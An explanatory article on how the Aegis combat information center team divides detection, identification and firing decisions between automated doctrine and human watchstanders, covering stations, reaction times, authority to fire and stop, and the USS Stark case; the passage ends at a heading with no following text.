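# Division of labor in the Aegis combat information center team

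## Aegis, the combat information center and the time available

The Aegis Combat System is the U.S. Navy's main ship-based defense against aircraft and missiles. It links a radar, computers and guided missiles so that one cruiser or destroyer can track many contacts at once and shoot at several of them. RCA developed the system starting in the late 1960s, and Lockheed Martin makes it today. The Navy installed a development model in a test ship, USS *Norton Sound*, in 1973, and USS *Ticonderoga* became the first operational warship with Aegis in 1983. By 2022 the United States and its allies had deployed 110 ships with Aegis.

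Aegis operators work in the combat information center (CIC), a compartment of consoles and large displays inside the ship. The British call it the operations room. The U.S. Navy introduced the CIC in 1942 and 1943, after its analysts traced many of the losses off Guadalcanal to poor procedure and disorganization. The room's purpose, which has changed little since, is to collect reports from radar, radio, lookouts and other ships, arrange them into one picture, and show it to the captain. On an Aegis ship, computers do much of the arranging, while a team of officers and enlisted sailors watches, corrects and directs them. It is an open question whether this division of labor catches the errors of machines and operators or passes them on.

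### What the machines do

For some years after the Second World War, sailors coordinated a ship's sensors and weapons by hand. According to Young's *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (1992), radar-directed antiair weapons ended that practice because the feedback loops between radar and missile needed computers. The study describes Baseline 4, the version of Aegis then in production. Later versions have new computers and, on the newest ships, a new radar, so the study's wiring details apply to the system as it was in 1992. The basic split between radar, command computers and weapon computers is still the easiest place to start in understanding the system.

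The radar on most Aegis ships, the SPY-1, steers its beams electronically and can search, track and help guide missiles at the same time. When it detects something, it automatically opens a track, which is the system's continuing record of one contact, with a number, position, course, speed and altitude. According to published figures, the radar can track well over 100 targets at ranges beyond 190 km.

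Tracks go to a group of computers called Command and Decision. It merges the ship's own tracks with those that other ships send by data link, evaluates which are threatening, and stores the rules for automatic action. It also drives the displays on most consoles in the CIC. Young notes that the ship cannot engage a track that is missing from the Command and Decision database. If Command and Decision and all its backups failed, the ship could not fire its antiair missiles, even though these computers play no part in guiding them.

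Once the Weapon Control System receives an engagement order, it calculates when a missile can launch and how to steer it in the middle of its flight, and prepares the missile. For many of the Navy's Standard missiles, it must also reserve time on an illuminator, a separate radar that lights up the target in the last seconds so that the missile can home in on the reflection. A ship has only three or four illuminators, so the system has to stagger the intercepts against several attackers.

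In Baseline 4, the captain's display drew only on the Command and Decision database and on information typed in by hand. People at different consoles therefore did not have independent views of the sky. A wrong identity in the database would appear on most of their screens at once, and a colleague could catch it only by checking the underlying evidence or having another source.

### From detection to assessment

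Navies traditionally divide an engagement into three stages: detect, control and engage. For surface warfare, Young breaks these down further into a repeating cycle of detection, classification, evaluation, decision, engagement and assessment. For air defense, the cycle has seven steps: detect, track, identify, warn, decide, fire and assess.

Aegis can detect an object and start tracking it without anyone's approval. Operators still matter at this stage because weather and other clutter can produce false tracks.

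Identification means labeling a track as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence includes the track's location, speed and course, its electronic emissions, and its reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio interrogation of the aircraft's transponder. A valid reply supports an identity, but the lack of one proves little because the transponder may be broken, switched off or absent. A machine can identify the track alone if the crew has activated the rules for doing so, or a person can do it by hand.

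A human operator warns the aircraft by radio, asking it to identify itself and telling it to turn away. Open sources describe no automatic Aegis function that issues such warnings, which would be pointless against a missile.

A person normally decides whether to engage and issues the engagement order at a console. In one mode, Aegis can make that decision itself, within limits the crew has set beforehand. Once the order is given, the system schedules, launches and guides the missile.

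Assessment is the step of determining whether the target has been destroyed. The radar provides most of the evidence, since a destroyed target breaks up or its track ends, but a person commonly makes the report. The U.S. Navy (2025) task list for fire controlmen, the enlisted sailors who run weapon control equipment across the fleet, includes reporting damage after an air engagement among a junior petty officer's duties. There is no public information on how far current Aegis software can determine whether a target was destroyed and order a second shot without human help.

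### Doctrine statements and engagement modes

*Fighting Doctrine*, a page of notes on fighting a surface ship, describes doctrine in the ordinary naval sense as numerous publications that together form a detailed "how to" manual. An Aegis doctrine statement, by contrast, is a rule entered in the ship's computers that specifies which tracks the system should identify or engage automatically, and under what conditions.

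A hypothetical rule might treat as hostile any track that is closing on the ship below a certain height and above a certain speed, inside a certain sector, with no friendly IFF reply. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, describes the general mechanism, in which people enter doctrine into the system by hand and the doctrine then adjusts and selects the automated reactions to threats.

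The clearest public list of the Aegis rules is in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Function | What the machine does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track and its data | Evaluate the track and assign an identity |
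| IFF doctrine | Interrogates transponders within a set area | Interpret the replies, unless identification is also automatic |
| Identification doctrine | Assigns an identity from location, speed, course and IFF | Check the label and correct it |
| Drop-track doctrine | Removes tracks that meet the criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter | Notice if a real contact has vanished |
| Auto SM doctrine | Picks out threatening targets and notifies the operators | Order the engagement |
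| Auto-Special doctrine | Engages and fires on threats that meet the set conditions | Halt the engagement if it is wrong |

The crew can switch on the three identification and track rules separately or together. The name Auto SM (for Standard Missile) is misleading because, according to CSET, a person must still act before a missile launches. Only Auto-Special removes that step. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI in warfare, likewise counts Aegis among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot.

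CSET's comparison gives Aegis two engagement modes, Auto SM and Auto-Special, which correspond to the "semiautomatic" and "automatic" modes on Patriot, the Army's land-based counterpart. A commonly repeated list instead gives Aegis four modes: manual, semi-automatic, automatic and auto-special. The Navy does use the first three terms, and *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* calls for manuals to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of pairing a threat with a weapon, but it applies to ships' combat systems in general. What the Aegis modes do is therefore fairly well established, but their names are less certain. CSET's account of the modes relies on a 1991 Navy training manual and Calfee's 2003 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*. The software has changed since both works appeared, and the Navy classifies the current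 settings.

A crew can automate some functions and not others, so describing the whole ship as "in automatic" is too simple. The crew may automate identification and keep every firing decision, or write an Auto-Special rule that covers only fast, low missiles from one direction. The computers will apply the conditions they are given, even if those conditions are badly chosen. Command authority determines who may activate or stop such a rule.

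### The time budget

The case for automatic rules is mostly a matter of geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the earth curves away beneath them, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden until it is close. The atmosphere bends the waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth as if its radius were a third larger than it is. The distance at which a radar can first see a target is then approximately

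d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in meters. For an antenna at 15 m and a missile at 5 m, the square roots are 3.87 and 2.24, and d is about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 84 seconds. At 800 m/s it needs 31 seconds.

The crew does not have all of that time, because its own missile takes some of it to reach the target. Suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, a round number for illustration, not the speed of any real missile. The time left before launch is the attacker's flight time to the intercept point minus the interceptor's flight time to that point.

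| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 84 s | 31 s |
| Time before launch, to intercept 10 km away | 41 s | 9 s |
| Time before launch, to intercept 5 km away | 62 s | 20 s |

In those seconds, the crew must form a track, identify it, decide whether to engage and prepare an interceptor. If four people speak in turn and each exchange takes five seconds, the talk alone uses up the 20 seconds available to intercept the faster missile at 5 km. Waiting also removes the chance of a second shot, because an 800 m/s missile that survives an intercept attempt at 5 km reaches the ship about six seconds later.

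Raising the antenna adds only limited warning time, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height. Going from 15 m to 30 m extends the view to about 32 km and adds some 22 seconds against the slower missile. An aircraft or another ship nearer to the threat can add far more time by sending the attacker's track over a data link before the attacker crosses the horizon. Clutter from the waves may reduce the warning time by delaying detection until the missile is well inside the theoretical limit.

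Because so little time is available, crews leave more work to machines and make more decisions in advance. A crew that cannot deliberate for twenty seconds during an attack can do so the evening before and enter the result as a doctrine statement. People can also plan their own actions in advance. The U.S. Navy's task list assigns tracking and engaging air targets to junior petty officers, and reserves developing pre-planned responses for the more senior chief petty officers. In both cases, the crew makes the judgment before the attack, when it must guess what the attack will look like.

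*Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explains that air defense still relies on human judgment because geography, environment and tactics vary widely. A rule that is safe in the open ocean may be dangerous under a civil air route.

High-flying aircraft give the team more time but are much harder to classify. An aircraft at 10,000 m is above the radar horizon at more than 400 km, so the radar's own range becomes the limit. One that appears at 190 km and flies at 250 m/s is more than twelve minutes away, which gives the team time to question it, compare reports and call it by radio. But a fighter and an airliner can look alike as tracks. In 1988, the crew of USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down.

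Time can run short even for this slower kind of decision. The 1991 training manual, in a passage that CSET quotes, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to examine a contact that did not reply. If time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." That is a sensible default against a sea-skimming missile, but with an aircraft it makes the lack of a correct reply a reason to shoot.

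### Supervising a fast machine

Three concepts from research on how people work with machines describe the crew's position. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for an automatic process, watches it and intervenes when needed. Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Automation bias means trusting a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, either by acting on it when it is wrong or by missing what it fails to show.

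A sailor with nine seconds to stop an Auto-Special engagement must already know, when the alert sounds, what is flying nearby and what the active rules will do. Yet the automation that makes the workload bearable also gives the sailor less reason to keep checking. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that military AI in general has this effect, because systems that lighten mental load also encourage people to hand over judgment they should have kept. A person at the console is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that he or she has the time, the information and the habit of doubting the display.

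Evidence on how well CIC teams manage this comes from written doctrine and training manuals, accident investigations, combat since 2023, controlled experiments, simulations, and comparison with the Army's Patriot crews. In *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, Calfee and Rowe modeled an Aegis team to see how skill, experience, fatigue and the number of aircraft affect its work, though the results of such simulations depend on the behavior the programmers wrote into them. Much of the other evidence is not public. The Navy withholds current settings, rules of engagement and reaction times because an enemy who knew the speeds, heights and distances in a ship's doctrine statements could plan an attack to avoid triggering them, or could provoke the ship into firing. The public record is fullest on failures serious enough to force a public investigation.

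## The watch stations and what each one does

Public descriptions of the Aegis CIC team cover different kinds of ships and different decades, so titles and layouts vary. Calfee's 2003 thesis covers the most air-defense stations, eleven on a cruiser directing air defense for a group of ships. It draws on interviews with instructors at the Navy's Aegis training center in San Diego. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a team of six officer students assembled for an experiment under Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a Navy research program on CIC teams. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated course for junior officers, covers ships with and without Aegis.

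The best public sources on current duties are the U.S. Navy's *Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) and *Fire Controlman (AEGIS) (FCA)* (2025). Operations specialists are the enlisted sailors who run CIC displays, identification equipment and tactical radios, while Aegis fire controlmen operate and repair the weapon system. Both documents list the tasks expected at each rank, but not which console a sailor uses.

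### The air-defense stations

On an Aegis ship defending itself, the main stations divide the work roughly as follows.

| Station | Information it sees | What it can do | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer (CO), the captain | Large screens, status boards, spoken reports | Order or forbid any action by the ship | Commanders outside the ship |
| Tactical action officer (TAO) | The same displays as the captain | Lead the watch team and fight the ship within delegated authority | Captain |
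| Air-defense coordinator (AAWC) | The shared track picture | Direct detection and identification, control assigned aircraft, pass on engagement orders | TAO |
| Identification supervisor (IDS) | The track picture and IFF replies | Interrogate transponders, enter the results, send radio queries and warnings when told to | AAWC |
| Tactical information coordinator (TIC) | Tracks from other ships and aircraft | Run the data links and maintain the tracks on them | AAWC and TAO |
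| Electronic warfare supervisor (EWS) | Radar signals from other ships and aircraft, plus the track picture | Identify the type of radar, alert the team, start countermeasures on order | TAO |
| Radar system controller (RSC) | The SPY-1 radar's detections and condition | Adjust the radar and report new contacts | TAO |
| Missile system supervisor (MSS) | Missile and engagement status | Fire missiles and the close-in gun when authorized | AAWC |
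| Air intercept controller (AIC) | The radar picture and pilots' reports | Direct fighters toward a contact | AAWC |
| Combat systems coordinator (CSC) | The condition of the equipment | Enter, activate and deactivate doctrine statements; get failed equipment working | TAO |

Calfee states who the radar, electronic warfare and missile stations report to. The reporting lines for the other enlisted stations are less certain and probably differ between ships. Station titles also vary. Calfee's "electronic warfare control officer" is called the electronic warfare supervisor elsewhere, and the Navy has shortened "anti-air warfare coordinator" to "air warfare coordinator" but often keeps the old abbreviation, AAWC.

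The tactical action officer represents the captain in using the ship's weapons and defending the ship. According to the U.S. Navy course, this officer is also the main evaluator in the CIC, weighing all available information to reach a decision or recommendation. The captain names qualified officers to this role in writing and usually gives them permission to release weapons.

The air-defense coordinator is responsible for how well the team identifies aircraft, but two of the people who supply the evidence, the radar controller and the electronic warfare supervisor, work directly for the tactical action officer. Reports therefore have to move across the formal chain of command as well as up it. The coordinator also authorizes the missile system supervisor to fire after someone with the proper authority approves the engagement.

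Identification begins with fairly junior sailors. The U.S. Navy lists verifying IFF information, resolving conflicts over a contact's identity, and recommending and validating classifications as tasks for an operations specialist at pay grade E4 (petty officer third class). It lists managing an engagement of air targets at E7 (chief petty officer). The order is reversed for Aegis fire controlmen. The Navy expects an E4 to be able to engage air targets and set up the weapon system to match the captain's battle orders, but lists classifying air contacts only from E6.

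The air intercept controller is an operations specialist specially trained to direct fighters. The controller must know each aircraft's combat performance, fuel use and remaining range, and what it needs to land in bad weather. The air-warfare lesson in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* describes three kinds of control. Under close control, the controller is responsible for bringing the fighter to the target. Under tactical control, the pilot has that responsibility, and the controller still sends information and instructions. Under broadcast control, the pilot plans and flies the intercept, and the CIC supplies information as needed. The lesson mentions F-14 fighters, so it probably predates their retirement in 2006.

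The combat systems coordinator keeps the radios, data links, IFF equipment and other systems running, and enters and activates doctrine statements. Both duties affect how far the rest of the team can trust the display. Operators need to know whether the ship's interrogator is working when they see no IFF reply, and whether a doctrine rule was responsible when a track changes identity.

### Surface warfare and the link to the bridge

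The same room also tracks ships and boats, supports the hunt for submarines and helps the bridge navigate. In the U.S. Navy course, a surface search radar operator detects and reports surface contacts, works out how close each will pass, and warns of any risk of collision. Surface radar also detects low-flying aircraft well, so this operator must report those to the weapon stations. That gives the air-defense team evidence from a second radar, provided the report reaches them.

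On larger ships, a surface watch officer may supervise the radar and plotting equipment. A surface and subsurface surveillance coordinator, often part of an embarked staff, coordinates the identification of surface contacts over a wider area and controls the forces and weapons used against them. A ship's weapons coordinator relays firing orders from the tactical action officer to the gun and missile crews, by voice or through the computer. On smaller ships, this position is called the weapons control officer. These titles come from older combat systems, and the stations with these duties may have different names on an Aegis ship.

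The CIC watch officer reports on radar and sonar searches to the officer of the deck, who is on the bridge and in charge of handling the ship safely. The watch officer also recommends courses and speeds. When a tactical action officer is on watch, the CIC watch officer also reports to that person about weapons and defense. The CIC keeps its own navigation plot and periodically compares it with the bridge's, which can reveal an error in either one.

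This arrangement depends on CIC officers offering help as well as answering questions. After a mishap involving a cruiser operating close to an aircraft carrier, a U.S. Navy mishap investigation board faulted the captain for putting insufficiently experienced officers on watch as tactical action officer and surface coordinator (*Findings of the MIB*, undated). The board believed that more experienced officers in those positions would have ensured good support for the bridge.

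### How information moves

According to the U.S. Navy course, part of the CIC's job is to discard nonessential information. So when an operator dismisses a faint radar return as clutter, no one higher up is likely to review that judgment.

Brintzinghoffer (1996), in *Naval Theater Ballistic Missile Defense (TBMD)*, describes the Aegis displays of the mid-1990s as large screens, automated status boards that summarized readiness and tactical data, and interactive stations for commanders and their tactical action officers. All of them drew their data from Command and Decision. In the setup that Johnston and colleagues used, the captain and tactical action officer worked with a simulation of this display system, while the other four team members had Command and Decision consoles. The electronic warfare supervisor also had a display that simulated the ship's SLQ-32 receiver, which picks up radar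 signals from other vessels and aircraft.

Operators also have their own numerical readouts. On the older consoles in the Navy's course, a small text display above the main screen shows details such as a track's course, speed, closest point of approach and time to intercept. Two people can look at the same symbol on a large screen while their readouts show numbers for different tracks, so they have to exchange track numbers to be sure they mean the same aircraft. Calfee notes that the TADMUS researchers found people under stress forgetting track numbers, mixing them up, and attributing one aircraft's past actions to another.

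The team uses voice for explanations, doubts and urgent orders. Many traditional shipboard circuits are sound-powered telephones, which need no outside electricity because the speaker's voice generates the signal. Some ships also have an integrated system that combines these with dial telephones and intercoms. The Navy's course lists the following circuits, though each ship's instructions set the details.

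| Circuit | Main use |
|---|---|
| JA | Orders from the captain and recommendations to the captain |
| JL | Visual sightings, passed between lookouts, bridge and CIC |
| 1JV | Engine, steering and line-handling orders |
| 2JS | Conversation among tactical consoles, sometimes including the TAO, weapons coordinator and bridge |
| 21JS | Surface radar contacts |
| 22JS | Long-range air radar contacts |
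| 81JS | Intercepted radar signals and the threat they suggest |

Separate circuits keep dozens of conversations from drowning one another out. But someone listening to one circuit may miss a warning on another, so a supervisor has to repeat it. The team in the 1999 experiment wore headsets to talk with one another and with researchers who played people outside the CIC.

Operators can also report by pressing a button that sends a standard message through the computer. This is faster than speaking and leaves the voice circuit free, but the sender may not know whether anyone has seen the message. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an early 2025 Station HYPO commentary by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a possible example from the cruiser *Gettysburg*. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its investigation. He said an operator had apparently identified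 a friendly jet from its radar signals and reported it by button, only for the message to get stuck in the computer. A spoken report might have reached the captain in time.

### Readiness conditions and watch sections

The number of people in the CIC depends on how soon the ship expects to fight. At general quarters, the whole crew goes to battle stations. In wartime steaming, part of the crew keeps the main weapons and sensors ready while the rest work or sleep. Peacetime steaming requires fewer people, and one person may cover duties that separate operators would handle in combat.

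According to the U.S. Navy course, the CIC watch officer is in charge of the CIC during peacetime steaming, and the tactical action officer takes over during wartime steaming and at general quarters. A surface search radar operator is on watch whenever the ship is underway. Under the current U.S. Navy standard for operations specialists, an E4 carries out the change from one CIC condition to another, an E5 supervises it, an E6 manages it and an E7 coordinates it.

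At every change of watch, operators brief their replacements on a situation that is only partly understood. Older procedures also call for written logs of air contacts and their identities. A log can show when a track became "unknown", but it may not show how confident the previous operator was.

A watch with ten stations needs 30 qualified people to fill three rotating sections and 40 to fill four. A fourth section gives everyone more rest but may force the captain to use less experienced watchstanders. In the cruiser mishap, the U.S. Navy board concluded that four sections had spread the bridge's experienced officers too thinly. It believed that three would have reduced the need to use inexperienced people and still allowed adequate rest.

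In their 2004 simulation, Calfee and Rowe compared an exhausted expert leading a rested team of novices with a rested novice leading an exhausted team of experts. The rested novices performed better on every measure except how quickly the team first detected aircraft by radar. Calfee and Rowe concluded that the team's condition matters more than its leader's. Nine air-defense experts gave the two trials average realism ratings of 5.00 and 4.67 out of 7, which modestly supports the result.

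### A second layer for the whole force

An Aegis ship may also carry the commander responsible for defending a group of ships against air attack. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes *Gettysburg* as having this role for its carrier strike group in 2024. When a ship has this role, its CIC contains two teams of decision-makers, one for the ship and one for the force, which share many sensors and operators.

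In Calfee's 2003 description, a force tactical action officer controls air defense for the group, makes the final decisions on how contacts are identified and when ships may fire, and can override lower-level decisions. A force air-defense coordinator manages identification over the whole area and assigns friendly aircraft. The coordinator can send a fighter to look at an unknown contact, but needs the force tactical action officer's approval to order an attack. Another station, Red Crown, checks the identities and missions of friendly aircraft as they leave and return to the carrier.

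The second layer requires some people to serve both the ship and the force. The ship's air-defense coordinator works for the ship's tactical action officer but receives much of the work from the force coordinator. The radar controller and electronic warfare supervisor also formally work for the ship, but the force officers rely on their reports. The tactical information coordinator becomes responsible for the entire group's data-link picture. The ship's tactical action officer must still defend the ship if an attack appears imminent. The strike-group commander is above both layers and is usually on the aircraft carrier.

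### An illustrative track

An imaginary ship is operating alone near a civil air route when its radar opens track 4127 on an aircraft 150 km away. The aircraft is flying toward the ship at an altitude of 9,000 m and a speed of 230 m/s, so it will be overhead in about eleven minutes. The system labels it unknown.

The **radar system controller** checks that the track is steady and not clutter, then reports its course, speed and altitude. These numbers fit an airliner as well as several types of military aircraft. If someone later says the aircraft is diving, the controller can check the claim against the radar data.

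**Tactical information coordinator.** Another ship has been sending a track that seems to be the same aircraft as track 4127, first seen climbing away from a civil airport. A correct match shows the team where the flight began, but a mistaken one attaches another aircraft's history to track 4127.

The **identification supervisor** interrogates the aircraft's transponder and gets no reply. The supervisor enters that result for others to see but leaves the aircraft labeled unknown.

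**Combat systems coordinator.** When asked about the equipment, the coordinator reports that the interrogator has been working only intermittently, which makes the missing reply even weaker evidence. The coordinator also checks whether any active doctrine statement could change the track's label as the aircraft approaches.

The **electronic warfare supervisor's** receiver picks up a weather radar of a type common on airliners, in the same direction as track 4127. A single bearing gives direction but not distance, so the signal could come from another aircraft along the same line. The supervisor reports this uncertainty aloud because pressing the "commercial radar" button would not convey it.

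**Air-defense coordinator.** The coordinator now has to weigh the aircraft's origin and radar signal, which suggest an airliner, against its silence and approaching course, which are reasons for caution. Calfee and Rowe modeled this judgment by adding up weighted scores for course, speed, altitude, radar signal, origin and IFF mode. Their thresholds, based on expert advice and naval practice, depended on the declared threat level. A score of 460 meant neutral at the lowest level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. The weights also changed with the threat level. The team's expectations before an aircraft appears can therefore change its label even if its behavior stays the same.

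**Air intercept controller.** The coordinator asks for a closer look, and the controller sends a fighter that is 100 km from the contact. The two aircraft close at a combined 500 m/s and meet in 200 seconds. During that time, the unknown aircraft flies another 46 km toward the ship, and the identification supervisor keeps calling it by radio, as directed.

A fighter pilot reports that a contact is an airliner. The air-defense coordinator recommends changing its identity to neutral, and the tactical action officer agrees. The identification supervisor enters the change, and the tactical information coordinator makes sure it goes out over the data link. The captain can overrule the decision at any point but does not. The missile system supervisor receives no order to fire.

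In this example, the identification supervisor enters the label, the air-defense coordinator recommends it, and the tactical action officer or captain settles any disagreement. The other stations can add evidence or challenge the label, but someone with more authority has to act on what they say. On a ship carrying the force air-defense commander, the force officers could impose a different label, perhaps using information from ships and aircraft that the local team cannot see directly.

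### What dividing the work buys and costs

The clearest gain is speed. If four stations each need 15 seconds to examine a contact, they can finish in 15 seconds by working at the same time, while one person would need a minute. The stations save this time only when their tasks are independent, and the air-defense coordinator still has to wait for the reports and combine them.

Specialists can also notice things that a generalist would miss. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, skill affected errors much more than speed. Moving from the lowest to the highest skill level changed the radar controller's error rate by 47 percent and task time by 3 percent. For the force tactical action officer, the figures were 63 and 2 percent. However, much of this difference follows from the model's design, which used skill to set each action's chance of success and experience to set how long it took.

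Separate stations provide a useful cross-check when they draw on different evidence. A radar track, a transponder reply, an intercepted signal and a pilot's visual report can each expose an error in the others. Agreement among people reading the same shared database adds little confirmation. The check also fails if the operator with the conflicting evidence assumes everyone else has already seen it.

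Every handoff takes time and can remove context. The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, a lessons-learned sheet from about 2021, describes a case on a ship without Aegis. An operator asked the ship's weapons coordinator for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The coordinator relayed the request to the tactical action officer, who approved it, and the coordinator passed the approval back. Two operators farther down the chain did not know the identity of the ships they were tracking and engaging. They could talk only to the operator giving them targets, so they had little basis for questioning the order.

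Summarizing reports can hide uncertainty from the captain. The electronic warfare supervisor knows how closely a signal matches a known radar, and the tactical information coordinator knows how doubtful a match between two tracks is. By the time the captain receives their reports, each of these assessments may have been reduced to a single word beside a symbol. Reporting every doubt would overwhelm the captain, so each operator has to judge which ones matter.

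No station has the whole picture. The captain has the broadest view but the least direct contact with the sensors, while the operators know their own evidence well but may not know what decision depends on it. If the captain loses track of events, the others have to notice and rebuild the picture from what each of them knows. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that investigators found *Gettysburg*'s team could not do this for its captain in December 2024.

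## Authority to fire and authority to stop

On a U.S. warship, authority to fire starts with the captain, who can delegate it but remains accountable for how others use it, even if the captain is asleep when the tactical action officer fires at the wrong aircraft. Article 0802 of the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990) makes a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship absolute. The captain may delegate authority to carry out details but stays responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command. The regulations have the force of law on the duties and authority of naval officers, and no other Navy directive may conflict with them.

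### Battle orders

The captain sets the terms of the delegation in battle orders, written instructions for a particular ship. The Federation of American Scientists' *Battle Orders*, an undated slide from a Navy command course, lists their minimum contents, including the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship, the choice of equipment modes, internal communications, and any changes to the standard manuals for that class of ship. According to the slide's notes, each captain decides how much latitude the tactical action officer has in releasing weapons. The notes also recommend engagement criteria or pre-planned responses so that the crew can ready weapons quickly if a peaceful situation turns into combat.

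The Navy does not publish the battle orders of its Aegis ships, so the exact limits on their tactical action officers are unknown. Under the standing U.S. rules of engagement, a unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A captain can let the tactical action officer use that authority without asking first, and can attach conditions, such as allowing immediate fire at an incoming missile but requiring a call to the captain before anyone fires at an aircraft. The captain cannot delegate more authority than he or she holds, so any restriction from a higher commander also binds the tactical action officer.

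No matter how much authority the battle orders delegate, the captain still decides who is fit to stand the watch, can forbid a shot, and can take that authority back at any time.

Activating an Auto-Special rule is also a kind of delegation, because whoever activates it approves in advance every engagement that meets its conditions. Public sources do not show whether captains usually keep the decision to activate a rule for themselves.

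The Navy's general guidance favors action. *Fighting Doctrine* quotes a baseline rule that surface ships should fight offensively, take the tactical initiative and inform superiors of the results. According to an accompanying note, the emphasis used to be on keeping superiors informed along the way. If superiors learn of an engagement only afterward, the people aboard have to catch any mistake themselves.

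### How tactical action officers qualify

In 2021 the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, introduced a nine-week course for Aegis tactical action officers. According to an April 2021 article from the Naval Education and Training Command, students spend at least 80 percent of the course in a simulated CIC. The center's commander said that missile defense classes had traditionally been 80 percent technical and 20 percent tactical, although most students needed the tactics.

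The course concentrates on four positions: the tactical action officer, the air-defense coordinator, the surface warfare coordinator and the ballistic missile defense officer. Each position has a mentor who has done the job in real operations, and other students fill the supporting stations. The class begins with single threats so that students can see how each type of missile flies. Students then practice sorting contacts into friendly, neutral, suspect and hostile before moving on to operations with carrier groups and defense against ballistic missiles. In the last scenarios, instructors put the team in unfavorable weather, geography and tactical positions, then grade each student as basic, intermediate, advanced or master.

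The article gives no results, so it does not show whether graduates make better decisions about firing. It also does not mention practice in stopping an engagement that has already begun, though the scenarios may include it.

A course is only part of qualifying. *This is the TAO…* (Okerman, 2019) describes the process on the aircraft carrier *John C. Stennis*, which does not have Aegis. Officers took a six-week course on the ship's self-defense system, then qualified in turn as watch officer in the combat direction center (a carrier's CIC), air defense weapons coordinator, and tactical action officer. The shipboard part typically took six to twelve months. Any officer aboard could apply, and the ship's cryptologic warfare officer had qualified. Both the Aegis and the carrier training may have changed since these descriptions appeared.

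### Ways to stop an engagement

A crew can stop an engagement at several points between labeling a track and the missile's arrival. Some actions cancel a single shot, while others disable a rule or a launcher.

| Step | Effect | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity change | Relabels the track, for example from hostile to neutral | The identification supervisor enters it; the tactical action officer or captain settles disputes |
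| Cease fire | Stops further shots at the target, but lets missiles in flight continue | The captain or tactical action officer orders it; the missile system supervisor carries it out |
| Hold fire | Stops firing in an emergency and keeps missiles in flight from reaching the target if possible | Same as for cease fire |
| Break engage | Cancels the engagement of a particular track | Probably the air-defense coordinator or missile system supervisor, at a console |
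| Disabling a doctrine statement | Keeps the rule from starting more automatic engagements | The combat systems coordinator, on orders from the tactical action officer or captain |
| Physical firing inhibit | Blocks the launch regardless of what the computers have ordered | On Aegis, a key switch in the CIC, presumably under the captain or tactical action officer |
| Missile destruct | Destroys a missile after launch, if the weapon allows it | Not clear from open sources |

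Joint U.S. air-defense terminology distinguishes "cease fire" from "hold fire." The difference matters when a missile is already heading toward a friendly aircraft, because a cease-fire order would let the missile continue.

The entries on the console controls are less certain. Public sources do not establish whether changing a track's identity cancels an engagement order that has already reached the Weapon Control System, or whether disabling a rule stops the engagements it has already started. A crew would need to know how its own version of the software behaves before relying on either effect.

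### The chance to use a veto

Many people in the CIC may object to a shot, and the Navy expects them to. Whether an objection has any effect depends on what the person knows, whom they can reach, and how much time is left. The nine seconds in the earlier example of an 800 m/s missile give someone time to say one thing to one person.

There may be even less opportunity to stop the engagement after launch. An interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s reaches an aircraft 20 km away in 20 seconds. In that time, someone has to notice the mistake, the order to abort has to reach the right console, and the missile has to respond.

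Team members also differ in their opportunity to stop an engagement. The missile system supervisor can refuse to press the button but has little independent evidence about the target. The captain, who can stop any engagement, may be on the bridge or asleep.

Automation changes what happens when the crew hesitates. If Aegis needs a human order to fire, it does not fire while the crew is distracted or doubtful. Under an Auto-Special rule, it fires unless someone notices the problem and vetoes the shot in time, even though the crew and its formal powers may be the same.

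### USS *Stark*: authority that nobody used

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, and 37 sailors died. *Stark*, which did not have Aegis, fired no weapons in its own defense.

The crew had known about the aircraft for roughly an hour, because an American radar plane had reported it. Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf to attack shipping bound for Iran, and the watch did not treat this one as a likely attacker. The captain had left the CIC, and a tactical action officer was on watch. The crew radioed their first warnings to the pilot only in the last minutes. The ship's Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically, stayed in standby.

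The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the rules of engagement allowed *Stark* to warn the aircraft and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend itself without waiting to be hit. The ship therefore had the authority it needed, but no one in the CIC recognized in time that the situation called for using it. Putting the Phalanx in automatic would have removed the need for a last-second order, although it is uncertain whether the gun could have stopped either missile from where it was mounted.

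### USS *Saratoga*: an order that nobody meant to give

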